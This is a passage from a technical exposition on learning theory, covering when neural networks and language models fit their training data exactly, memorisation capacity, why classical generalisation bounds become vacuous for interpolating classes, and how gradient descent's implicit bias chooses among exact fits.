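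*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) drops this restriction and covers many architectures, including a common type of transformer. Wang proves that from almost every starting point, gradient descent gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, and that such a point is a global minimum unless it lies in an exceptional set of zero volume. But such a set can still contain points where the gradient is zero. For example, a network of tanh units without thresholds has zero gradient when all its weights are zero, although it then outputs 0 for every input. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence for an exact fit therefore still comes mainly from experiments.

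### Language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text, and it usually trains on most of the text only once or a few times.

During the first pass, the model has not yet trained on the text in the next batch, so its loss on that batch measures its risk. On average, this loss cannot fall below the Bayes risk, which is positive because the context does not determine the next token. For example, if two continuations are equally likely, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.5, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (1 bit). With repeated passes, this limit no longer applies to the training loss, because the model can learn which continuation occurred in each document.

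Whether a model has room to fit its training data exactly depends on its capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* measures capacity using sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information and has no pattern to learn. If a model gives a sequence probability p, an ideal code based on the model can store the sequence in −log₂ p bits. The number of bits saved, relative to 704, is the amount the model has memorised, which is about 0 before training and 704 after perfect memorisation. As the training set gets larger, the total saving across its sequences grows at first and then levels off at the model's capacity.

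Every model with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the amount memorised levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra bits for storage.

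The figure depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. Another estimate is that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts. Basareh and colleagues point out that this estimate came from runs of 50 to 200 passes over the data, although recall kept improving up to about 1,000 passes. They also measure memorisation differently. They count a fact as memorised if the correct answer gets the highest probability, whereas the measure in bits also depends on how high that probability is.

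These differences matter little at the scale of pretraining. *How much do language models memorize?* gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters (about 32 gigabytes) trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 7 terabytes of text). At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 0.002 bits per token. Even using all 32 bits of every parameter, it could store only 0.017. A model that predicted every token of the training text correctly would amount to a copy of the text compressed more than 200 times, far more than any known method achieves. So the assumption that the class can fit any sample fails here, and more passes over the data would not change that.

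### Repeating scarce text

The situation is different for smaller collections of text, and repetition is becoming more common. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3 per cent while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the value of repeated data falls towards zero after a few passes, and much longer training makes predictions on new text worse.

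Kim and colleagues simulated this shortage by training models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters could store 5.4 bits per token. This is slightly more than the loss of roughly 5 bits per token that they predict an infinitely large model would have on new text. The larger models clearly had enough capacity to fit their training data exactly.

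With the usual weight decay, more passes over the training data steadily lowered the training loss, but the loss on new text eventually rose. The lowest losses on new text came from 8 to 16 passes and weight decay 8 to 32 times the usual strength, and weight decay that strong works against an exact fit.

Overfitting sets in quickly when the training set is very small. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports results for models with 134 and 336 million parameters trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Their loss on new text was lowest after about five passes through the data and had risen by 2.7 to 2.8 nats by the 32nd, so the typical probability they gave the correct next token fell by a factor of 15 to 17. Randomly replacing some tokens during training reduced the rise in loss but did not prevent it. *Diffusion Language Models are Super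 Data Learners* (2025) shows, in runs of up to 1,000 passes, that diffusion language models, which learn to reconstruct corrupted text, also overfit eventually.

A model can also see a small part of its data many times and the rest only once. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that varied the number of repeats while keeping repeated documents at 10 per cent of the training tokens, so more repeats meant fewer different repeated documents. The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. This may be because a model can memorise a few documents using little of its capacity, while many documents repeated only a few times are almost as useful as new text. Whether or not this is right, the average training loss can stay well above zero while the model fits some documents almost exactly.

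### Fine-tuning on small datasets

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models fit such data. They trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. Every run in the comparison had 51,200 updates, so runs that made more passes over their data used fewer different examples. They checked how often the model's top prediction matched the next token of a training solution, given the correct tokens before it.

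Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, predicted 75.7 per cent of training tokens correctly after one pass over 51,200 examples. This share rose to 84.1 per cent after four passes over 12,800 examples, 98.0 per cent after 16 passes over 3,200, and 100.0 per cent after 32 passes over 1,600. Because the last figure is rounded, there could still be two wrong tokens in a solution of 5,000. As the training loss approached zero, the loss on new solutions rose, but benchmark scores improved until the fit was almost perfect. The fit depended mainly on the number of passes. After 16 passes, it was nearly perfect for both 200 and 3,200 examples.

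In practice, training often stops much earlier. Kopiczko and colleagues list two passes over more than two million examples for Olmo 3 and two to three passes for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They list 15 for LIMO, which was trained on a small curated set. If these models learned at a similar rate, the first two would have mispredicted about a fifth of their training tokens, while LIMO would have come close to an exact fit.

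### Where training error reaches zero

| Setting | Does training error reach zero? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel methods with a strictly positive definite kernel and distinct inputs | Yes | The equations have an exact solution, which Zhang and colleagues computed for MNIST |
| Very wide networks with one hidden layer and squared loss | Yes, in the limit of long training | Proof by Du and colleagues, for widths far beyond practice |
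| Image classifiers on CIFAR-10, true labels | Yes, or within 0.2 per cent | Experiments by Zhang and colleagues, with and without regularisers |
| Image classifiers on CIFAR-10, random labels | Yes, or within 0.7 per cent without regularisers; AlexNet fails with weight decay | Experiments by Zhang and colleagues |
| Inception on ImageNet, true labels | Almost without regularisers (99.5 per cent accuracy); no with all three (92.2 per cent) | Experiments by Zhang and colleagues |
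| Small transformers on random facts or sequences | Yes, up to the model's capacity | Experiments by Basareh and colleagues and in *How much do language models memorize?* |
| Language-model pretraining on trillions of tokens | No | Parameters hold too few bits; in a single pass, the loss cannot fall below the Bayes risk on average |
| Pretraining with many passes over scarce text | Training loss keeps falling, but the best models use only 8 to 16 passes and strong weight decay | Experiments by Kim and colleagues on 200 million tokens |
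| Fine-tuning, one to four passes | No (76 to 89 per cent of tokens correct) | Experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues on three models |
| Fine-tuning, 32 or more passes over at most 1,600 examples | Yes, to within rounding | Experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues on three models |

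## What zero training error does to the classical error bounds

Zero training error can be strong evidence that a function has low risk. A function with risk 0.014 labels a random example correctly with probability 0.986, so its chance of labelling all of 50,000 independent examples correctly is about 10⁻³⁰⁶. But a large class may contain so many poor functions that one of them fits the sample by luck.

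### A guarantee for finite classes

Lecture notes from Princeton University turn this reasoning into a bound. Let |F| be the number of functions in the class, and call a function bad if its risk is above ε. Then:

P(a given bad function fits all n examples) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

P(at least one bad function fits all n examples) ≤ |F|·e^(−εn)

The second line adds up the probabilities for all the bad functions, of which there are at most |F|. Setting |F|·e^(−εn) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in F with no training errors satisfies

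R(f) ≤ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/n.

For a class of 2^1000 functions, ln|F| is about 693, so with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the error bound is about 0.014. The bound holds for whichever function with zero training error the algorithm picks.

The guarantee is weaker when no function fits perfectly. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) bounds the estimation error of ERM by √((2/n)·ln((|F| + 1)/δ)), which is about 0.17 for the same numbers. Halving this bound takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much for the zero-error bound.

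As the sample grows, a class of this size soon becomes very unlikely to fit noisy labels exactly. If the Bayes risk is 0.1, each function fits all n examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, so the probability that at least one of the 2^1000 functions fits 7,000 examples is below 10⁻¹⁹.

The bound is vacuous for the larger class of functions in Zhang and colleagues' Inception network. The network has 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each, so ln|F| is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 730, but an error rate can't exceed 1. For that number of examples, the bound drops below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 2,250 such weights. Using the weaker bound, Sutherland calculates that a 100-megabyte network would need about 28 billion examples to guarantee an estimation error below 0.2 with probability one half.

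The bound is large partly because it adds up probabilities for every function separately. As Sutherland points out, changing one weight by 0.00001 counts as a new function, even though the errors barely change. But for a class that fits every sample, the bound is still too large to be useful after such near-duplicates are removed. With binary labels, the class must contain at least 2ⁿ functions, one for each labelling, so the bound is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, which is worse than the error rate of a coin flip. With ten possible labels, it is at least ln 10, or about 2.3.

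### VC and Rademacher bounds

VC theory avoids the duplicates by counting labellings. Let m(n) be the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on n inputs. The course notes in Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* bound the probability that D, the largest gap in the class, exceeds ε:

P(D > ε) ≤ 4·m(2n)·exp(−nε²/8).

Thresholds on a line produce only n + 1 labellings of n inputs, so for ε = 0.1 the right-hand side falls from about 0.30 with 10,000 examples to about 0.000002 with 20,000. But if a class shatters n inputs, m(2n) is at least 2ⁿ. Even for ε = 1, the right-hand side is at least 4·2ⁿ·exp(−n/8), which is above 1 for every n and grows with n.

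A finite VC dimension d eventually stops this growth. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give the standard result that m(n) ≤ (en/d)^d once n reaches d, so the exponential factor wins for large enough samples. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, quote an explicit version in which, with probability 1 − δ, every gap is below

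√((8d·ln(2en/d) + 8·ln(4/δ))/n).

For large samples, the bound is about 3.7 when the number of examples n equals the VC dimension d. It falls below 1 only when n is at least about 44 times d. The VC dimension of ReLU networks with p parameters and L layers can be of order pL, up to logarithmic factors, so a network with more parameters than examples usually has far too few examples for the bound to be useful.

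The Rademacher bound also becomes trivial, by a simpler argument. A class that fits every labelling has Rademacher complexity 1. Its 0–1 losses have half that complexity, because a loss changes by 1 when a prediction changes by 2. The bound is twice the complexity of the losses, so it equals 1, which no error rate can exceed.

A sharper proof would not remove the problem, because Bartlett and colleagues also give a lower bound. On average, D is at least half the Rademacher complexity of the losses, minus √(ln 2/(2n)). For a class that fits every binary labelling of 50,000 inputs, this lower bound is about 0.25, so some function in the class has a large gap.

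Zhang and colleagues drew this conclusion from their random-label experiments, because Rademacher complexity measures almost exactly how well a hypothesis class can fit random labels. The gap between training and test error for their Inception network was about 0.14 with the true labels and 0.90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the images and the sample size has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 0.90.

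Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions that counts only labellings fitted with a given margin. This dimension has the same problem unless the network is further restricted. They also apply the argument to uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one training example can change an algorithm's losses. Uniform stability is also the same for true and random labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly notes that the experiments show that bounds based only on architecture are too weak, but do not establish how well a network generalises on real labels.

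### Noise and the generalisation gap

Label noise causes a separate problem. If the Bayes risk is q, every function has risk at least q. An interpolator has empirical risk 0, so its generalisation gap is at least q however large the sample is, even though its estimation error can be zero.

In the example from the beginning, the label is −1 with probability q = 0.1 whatever the input. The class of all functions on the interval contains these three interpolators, among many others:

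| Interpolator | Training error | Risk and generalisation gap | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 everywhere except at training points labelled −1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour rule | 0 | about 0.18 | about 0.08 |
| −1 everywhere except at training points labelled +1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The first interpolator has the Bayes risk because a new input has probability zero of matching any of the finitely many training points. An algorithm can find this interpolator without knowing the distribution by predicting the sample's majority label everywhere except at the training points with the other label. With a large sample, the majority label is almost certainly +1.

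In this class, the gap of an interpolator equals 0.1 plus its estimation error. The standard derivation bounds the estimation error by the gap and so cannot detect when it is zero. Suppose that 104 of 1,000 training labels are −1. Let g be the first interpolator and h the function that always outputs +1. The three brackets from the earlier derivation are then:

R(g) − Rₙ(g) = 0.100 − 0 = 0.100

Rₙ(g) − Rₙ(h) = 0 − 0.104 = −0.104

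Rₙ(h) − R(h) = 0.104 − 0.100 = 0.004

The three brackets add up to zero, as they should. But the classical argument bounds the middle bracket above by zero, which discards the −0.104 that cancels the other two. With noisy labels, an interpolator's training error is about q lower than h's, entirely because it memorises the noise.

Noise rules out a bound on the gap that goes to zero as the sample grows, but a bound that stays above zero can still be informative. With q = 0.1, a bound of 0.12 on the gap would put an interpolator's risk within 0.02 of the best possible. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who give the general inequality, conclude that bounds on the gap would be vacuous for interpolators, which is too strong if vacuous means no better than the statement that an error rate is at most 1.

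The argument is weak when the labels have almost no noise, because q is then close to zero. Even then, the VC and Rademacher bounds are vacuous if the class fits every labelling.

### Fresh labels at the training inputs

In regression with fixed inputs, one can calculate exactly how much error fitting the noise adds. Suppose the training label at xᵢ is yᵢ = μ(xᵢ) + εᵢ and a fresh label there is yᵢ* = μ(xᵢ) + εᵢ*, where μ(xᵢ) is the average label at xᵢ and the noise terms are independent with mean zero and variance σ². An interpolator predicts yᵢ, so its error on the fresh label is yᵢ* − yᵢ = εᵢ* − εᵢ, and its expected squared error is 2σ². Predicting μ(xᵢ) would give σ², so every interpolator has an excess error of σ².

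This is a special case of a result known as Efron's optimism theorem. For any method with predictions ŷᵢ at the training inputs,

E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² − E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = 2E(yᵢŷᵢ) − 2E(yᵢ*ŷᵢ) = 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

The expected squares of yᵢ and yᵢ* are equal and cancel. The last step holds because the fresh label yᵢ* is independent of the prediction. The average of this difference over the training inputs is the optimism, the amount by which training error understates the error on fresh labels. The optimism is larger when each training label has more influence on its own prediction.

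Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, explain what this means for model complexity. Classical statistics defines a method's degrees of freedom as the sum of these covariances divided by σ². Least squares with p linearly independent features has p degrees of freedom, and its optimism is 2σ²p/n. If the true function is linear in the features, σ² = 1 and n = 100, the errors are:

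| Features | Training error | Error on fresh labels at the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.0 |

Every interpolator has exactly n degrees of freedom, so this measure does not distinguish good interpolators from bad ones. In a simulation by Patil and colleagues with 100 examples and up to 300 features, the degrees of freedom rose to 100 and stayed there, while the error at new inputs kept changing.

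Interpolators differ only at new inputs. Suppose μ is constant and the inputs are continuous. One interpolator predicts the sample mean everywhere except at the training points, where it predicts the observed labels. Its expected squared error at a new input is σ²(1 + 1/n). The nearest-neighbour rule copies the noise of one training label to each new input, so its error there is 2σ². At the training inputs, both have error 2σ². The notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) makes the same point about interpolators in general.

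*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) shows that the optimism at new inputs equals the optimism at the training inputs plus the changes in squared bias and variance between the two. For the sample-mean interpolator, the predictions have variance σ² at the training inputs but only σ²/n elsewhere, so the change in variance is −σ²(1 − 1/n), which removes almost all the excess error. For the nearest-neighbour rule, both changes are zero.

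The same thing happens in classification. If labels are wrong with probability q, a memorised label disagrees with a fresh label for the same input with probability 2q(1 − q), or 0.18 when q = 0.1. Every interpolator has this error rate on fresh labels at the training inputs, but only some, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, also have it at other inputs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Perhaps a better algorithm could come with a guarantee for such a rich class. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out. It is the worst-case result from the beginning: if n is at most half the VC dimension of F, every algorithm has, on some distribution, a risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although a function in F has zero risk. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves it in four steps:

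1. Choose 2n inputs that F shatters, make them equally likely, and label each one by a fair coin flip. Whatever the result, some function in F has zero risk.
2. A sample of n examples reveals at most n of these labels. A new input is therefore unseen with probability at least 1/2, and the algorithm then predicts its label wrongly half of the time. The expected risk is at least 1/4.
3. Since 1/4 is an average over labellings, at least one particular labelling has an expected risk of at least 1/4. This labelling gives the distribution in the theorem.
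4. Let p be the probability that the risk is above 1/8 for this labelling. The expected risk is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

The bad distribution depends on both the algorithm and the sample size. For a class with infinite VC dimension, no sample size is therefore sufficient for every distribution, but an algorithm may still succeed on each distribution given enough data. Stone's majority vote does this without interpolating. It still has no single sample size that is sufficient for every distribution, so avoiding an exact fit does not restore that guarantee.

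A different no-free-lunch result concerns averages. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) illustrates it with three binary labels that an algorithm predicts in turn. Across the eight possible sequences, any deterministic algorithm makes no errors on one, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on one. If all eight are equally likely, its expected error rate is 1/2. But this assumption makes past labels uninformative about future ones, and Sutherland points out that the real world is not uniformly random.

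In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that when n is at most half the VC dimension, no estimate of an interpolator's risk based only on the training sample, the fitted function and the class is always accurate to much better than 1/8. On the same 2n inputs, an algorithm may have guessed all the unseen labels correctly, so that its risk is 0, or filled them in at random, so that its expected risk is at least 1/4. The sample and the fitted function can look the same in both cases, so any single estimate is off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

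Gastpar and colleagues show that such estimates fail for at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider. But they give arbitrary labellings the same weight as natural ones, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a bound would fail in practice.

Held-out data avoids the difficulty, because the fitted function does not depend on that data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on 10,000 test images is within 0.014 of the risk with probability 0.95, however many functions the class contains. The test error rate measures how well a model predicts, but does not explain why it predicts well.

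### What fails and what remains true

When a class is rich enough to interpolate the training data, we lose a guarantee that covers all distributions and all empirical risk minimisers at once. This does not contradict any theorem. The zero-error bound still holds for a class of 2^52,780,864 functions, but its value is 730, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a learning algorithm can succeed on a particular distribution without a guarantee that covers all of them.

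Restricting the distributions can bring back a guarantee for all minimisers. Yu and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. They assume that inputs with different labels are at least some fixed distance apart, and that a network of width W₀ classifies every input correctly with an output of size at least c. Then every network of width W > W₀ that minimises the cross-entropy on n examples has an error rate of at most order

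W₀/(cW) + (W₀ + c)/(c√n),

leaving out factors for the input dimension, the activation function and the confidence level, and a further term of order 1/√n. Greater width makes this bound smaller, because a wide network can contain many copies of the small one. Their outputs add up, which lowers the smallest achievable loss.

The no-free-lunch theorem still applies, because the random labellings in its proof require a W₀ too large for the bound to be useful. Yu and colleagues also show that for some distributions, every minimiser predicts poorly if the sample has fewer than about W₀ examples. Their positive result does not cover noisy labels, because the assumption about distances makes the Bayes risk zero. It also does not cover every interpolator, because a network can classify all training examples correctly without minimising cross-entropy.

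The other possibility is to restrict the minimisers. Description-length bounds do this by giving some functions in the class a stronger guarantee than others. Considering only the functions that gradient descent returns may not be enough. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases in which these functions all have low risk but uniform convergence over them still gives a vacuous bound.

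## Why empirical risk minimisation no longer picks out one model

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the definition of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does not specify how to choose between minimisers. The choice hardly matters for large samples in a class with uniform convergence, because every minimiser's risk is close to the lowest in the class. But in a class that fits every sample, the minimisers can have very different risks. Mücke and Steinwart prove an extreme case in which, as the sample grows, the risk of one interpolating minimiser approaches the lowest possible value while the risk of another in the same class approaches the highest.

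### A good and a bad minimiser in the same class

The good minimiser is consistent, meaning that its risk converges to the Bayes risk. The bad minimiser's risk converges to the risk of the reversed Bayes predictor, which swaps the Bayes predictor's +1 and −1 outputs. The theorem allows noisy labels, and its only condition on the inputs is that the probability of a small cube shrinks at least in proportion to the cube's width.

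For classification, the construction has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cubes of equal width. In one dimension, these are intervals.
2. In each cube, predict the majority label of the training examples there. This is called a histogram rule.
3. Around each training point whose label differs from the prediction, place a tiny box that stays inside the cube and overlaps no other box. Inside the box, predict the training label. The result is the good interpolator.
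4. For the bad interpolator, reverse the prediction in every cube and then repeat step 3.

With n examples, each box extends at most 2⁻ⁿ from its training point in every direction. If a point lies too close to the edge of a cube, shifting the whole grid slightly solves the problem.

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1. The label is +1 with probability 0.9 in the left half and 0.1 in the right half, so the Bayes risk is 0.1. The ten training inputs are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. Their labels are +1 on the left except at 0.25, and −1 on the right except at 0.85. With two intervals of width 0.5, the good interpolator outputs +1 on the left and −1 on the right, except in boxes around 0.25 and 0.85. Each box is 2 × 2⁻¹⁰ wide, or about 0.002. Together they cover 0.4 per cent of the input range, so the risk is about 0.103.

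The bad interpolator outputs −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and needs boxes around the other eight points. These boxes cover 1.6 per cent of the interval, and its risk is about 0.888. Both functions fit all ten labels. Reversing only the left half gives a third interpolator, with a risk of about 0.5. With 20 examples, even boxes around all the points would cover less than 0.004 per cent of the interval.

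For the good interpolator to be consistent, the cubes must shrink, but slowly enough that the number of examples in each keeps growing. With 1,000 examples, an interval of width 0.1 contains about 100 of them, and with a million, an interval of width 0.01 contains about 10,000. Mücke and Steinwart show that, for squared loss, the good interpolator can converge almost as fast as any method can, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the choice of width.

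The theorem also holds for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, under squared loss or hinge loss. Such a network is continuous, so its output cannot jump at the edge of a box. Mücke and Steinwart therefore use functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, changing steadily within a thin margin. In d dimensions, each function uses 2d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. There are at most n cubes and n boxes, so 4dn units in the first layer and 2n in the second are enough for both interpolators.

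These networks are far from practical. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, with 2,352 dimensions and 50,000 examples, the first layer would have about 470 million units. The histogram rule would also fail on such data, because even splitting each dimension in two gives 2²³⁵² cubes, almost all of them without a training example. Mücke and Steinwart call their training algorithm fast but useless for practical purposes. The theorem proves that an exact fit alone guarantees nothing about risk, but it does not show that ordinary training would ever find a network like the bad one.

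### How gradient descent chooses among exact fits

When many functions fit the sample exactly, the one that training returns depends on the algorithm and its starting point. An algorithm's tendency towards particular solutions is called its implicit bias. *Living la Vida Loca* (Boyer, 2022) derives this bias exactly for least squares with more features than examples.

As before, X is the matrix of feature vectors, and its n rows are linearly independent. The loss is ‖y − Xw‖²/(2n), and gradient descent with step size η updates the weights by

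w ← w + (η/n)·Xᵀ(y − Xw).

Starting from w = 0, the argument is as follows:

1. Every update is a weighted sum of the rows of X, so the weights always have the form w = Xᵀα for some vector α.
2. Each step multiplies the vector of errors, y − Xw, by I − (η/n)XXᵀ. All eigenvalues of XXᵀ are positive because the rows are independent. If η is at most n divided by the largest eigenvalue, the errors shrink to zero, so the limit fits the sample exactly.
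3. Substituting w = Xᵀα into Xw = y gives α = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The limit is therefore w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.
4. Let v be any other exact fit. Then X(v − w) = 0, so v − w is perpendicular to every row of X and hence to w. By Pythagoras, ‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖², so v is longer than w.

Gradient descent from zero thus converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, although the loss contains no term that penalises long weight vectors.

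In the earlier case of one training example with features (1, 1) and label 2, every update changes both weights by the same amount. With η = 0.25, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.75, 0.75), and converge to (1, 1). The error halves at each step. Starting from (1, −1), the weights converge to (2, 0) instead. In general, they converge to the exact fit closest to the starting point.

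Boyer shows that the same holds for momentum and stochastic gradient descent, if they converge, because their updates are also sums of rows. It does not hold for optimisers such as Adam, which scale the steps separately for each weight. An algorithm that made the steps for the first weight three times as large as those for the second would go from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5).

The minimum-norm solution also depends on the scale of the features. If the second feature is recorded in units half as large, the training input becomes (1, 2) and the minimum-norm weights are (0.4, 0.8). The prediction for a new input whose second feature is zero changes from 1 to 0.4. Choosing the minimum norm therefore favours some functions over others based partly on how the inputs are described. Whether this choice leads to a low risk depends on the data.

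### The maximum-margin solution for logistic loss

Training on two-class problems usually uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)), the two-class form of cross-entropy. Suppose the sample is linearly separable, meaning that some w makes y⟨w, x⟩ positive for every example. Then no w minimises the loss, because doubling such a w always lowers it. Gradient descent makes w longer without limit, and its implicit bias is towards the direction that w approaches.

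The margin of a unit vector w is the smallest value of y⟨w, x⟩ in the sample, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the direction of w under gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin. Unlike the limit for least squares, this limit does not depend on the starting point (*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, 2018).

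In Boyer's sketch of the argument, each example pulls w towards yx with a strength close to exp(−y⟨w, x⟩). When w has length 10, an example at distance 1 from the boundary pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one at distance 2, so the nearest examples eventually determine the direction of w. A separating direction that is a non-negative weighted sum of the nearest examples yx is exactly the one with the largest margin.

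The convergence is very slow. Take two examples with label +1, at (2, 0) and (0, 1), and replace the logistic loss by the exponential loss, which is almost the same when the loss is small. With w = (a, b), the total loss is exp(−2a) + exp(−b). Gradient descent from zero with very small steps gives, after time t,

a = ½·ln(1 + 4t) and b = ln(1 + t).

The margin is largest when b/a = 2, which puts both examples equally far from the boundary. At t = 100, the loss is 0.012 and the ratio is 1.54. At t = 10⁶, the loss is about 10⁻⁶ and the ratio is 1.82. At t = 10¹², the ratio is still only 1.90. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why continuing to train can help long after the training error reaches zero.

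*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that if the maximum-margin direction separates the classes widely, standard margin bounds guarantee low risk. The width of the margin depends on the data, so the implicit bias alone does not guarantee a wide one.

### What carries over to deep networks

The known results for deep networks are weaker. Many concern homogeneous networks, for which multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^M for some fixed M. For example, doubling all weights in a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no thresholds multiplies its output by 8. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier proofs that, under the exponential loss, the weights of a homogeneous network grow without limit and their direction converges once the average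 loss over n training examples falls below 1/n, which implies that every example is classified correctly.

The limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for finding the shortest weight vector with y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. These conditions hold at well-behaved optima, but they can also hold at points that are not optimal, just as a zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum. Cai and colleagues extend the result to approximately homogeneous networks, including networks with residual connections, if training first reaches a sufficiently small loss.

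For linear models, a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem is the maximum-margin solution. For ReLU networks, *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that such a point may not even be a local optimum. With two layers and reasonable random starting weights, this happens with a probability that does not vanish. Gradient descent therefore does not always maximise the margin of a neural network.

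The optimiser also matters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin relative to a norm, and different norms can favour different solutions. All these results describe the limit as training continues forever, and the example with two training points suggests that a real run can stop far from that limit.

### Whether the optimiser does the selecting

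Perhaps most interpolators predict well, so almost any method of choosing one would work. Three studies from 2026 test this idea by examining how well a randomly chosen interpolator predicts.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies ReLU networks of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from all settings within fixed bounds that fit the n training examples. If a much smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the true function, the sampled network's error rate is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. A prediction counts as an error if it differs from the true value by more than a small tolerance.

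A large network of width W and depth D can contain a small one of width w in many ways. If only w units per layer affect the output, the connections into those units must have roughly the right values, which restricts about wWD weights. The remaining weights, most of the W²D in total, can take almost any values. Such settings make up about q^(−wWD) of all settings, where q depends on the required precision. A setting with an error rate above ε fits n noise-free examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Once εn is well above wWD·ln q, settings that contain the small network fill far more of the space of exact fits than settings with error rates above ε.

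With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 10, the network has about 100,000 weights, but the bound for 50,000 examples is about 0.2, ignoring constants and logarithms. Madhow and Wang also allow a fraction ε of the training labels to be corrupted, in which case the bound approaches order Wε for large samples. This guarantee is weak for wide networks, since with 1 per cent corruption Wε is already 1 at a width of 100.

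The result for linear classifiers is less favourable. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, consider Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples and a signal whose strength does not grow with the dimension. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of the interpolators have nearly the same error. Gradient descent on the logistic loss finds an interpolator with lower error than these, so its implicit bias matters in this setting. The typical interpolator's error falls when the signal is stronger or there are more examples per dimension.

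Experiments with randomly sampled neural networks have also given conflicting results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these experiments used training sets of different sizes. They estimated the joint distribution of training and test accuracy over all weight settings of networks with binary weights. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits the two theoretical results, since Madhow and Wang's bound is informative only for large n, and Chen and El Alaoui find the advantage of gradient descent where examples are scarce. The optimiser's contribution therefore probably depends on the amount of data as well as on the architecture.

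### When every minimiser predicts well

The theorem by Yu and colleagues from the previous section seems to contradict Mücke and Steinwart, because it bounds the error of every minimiser.

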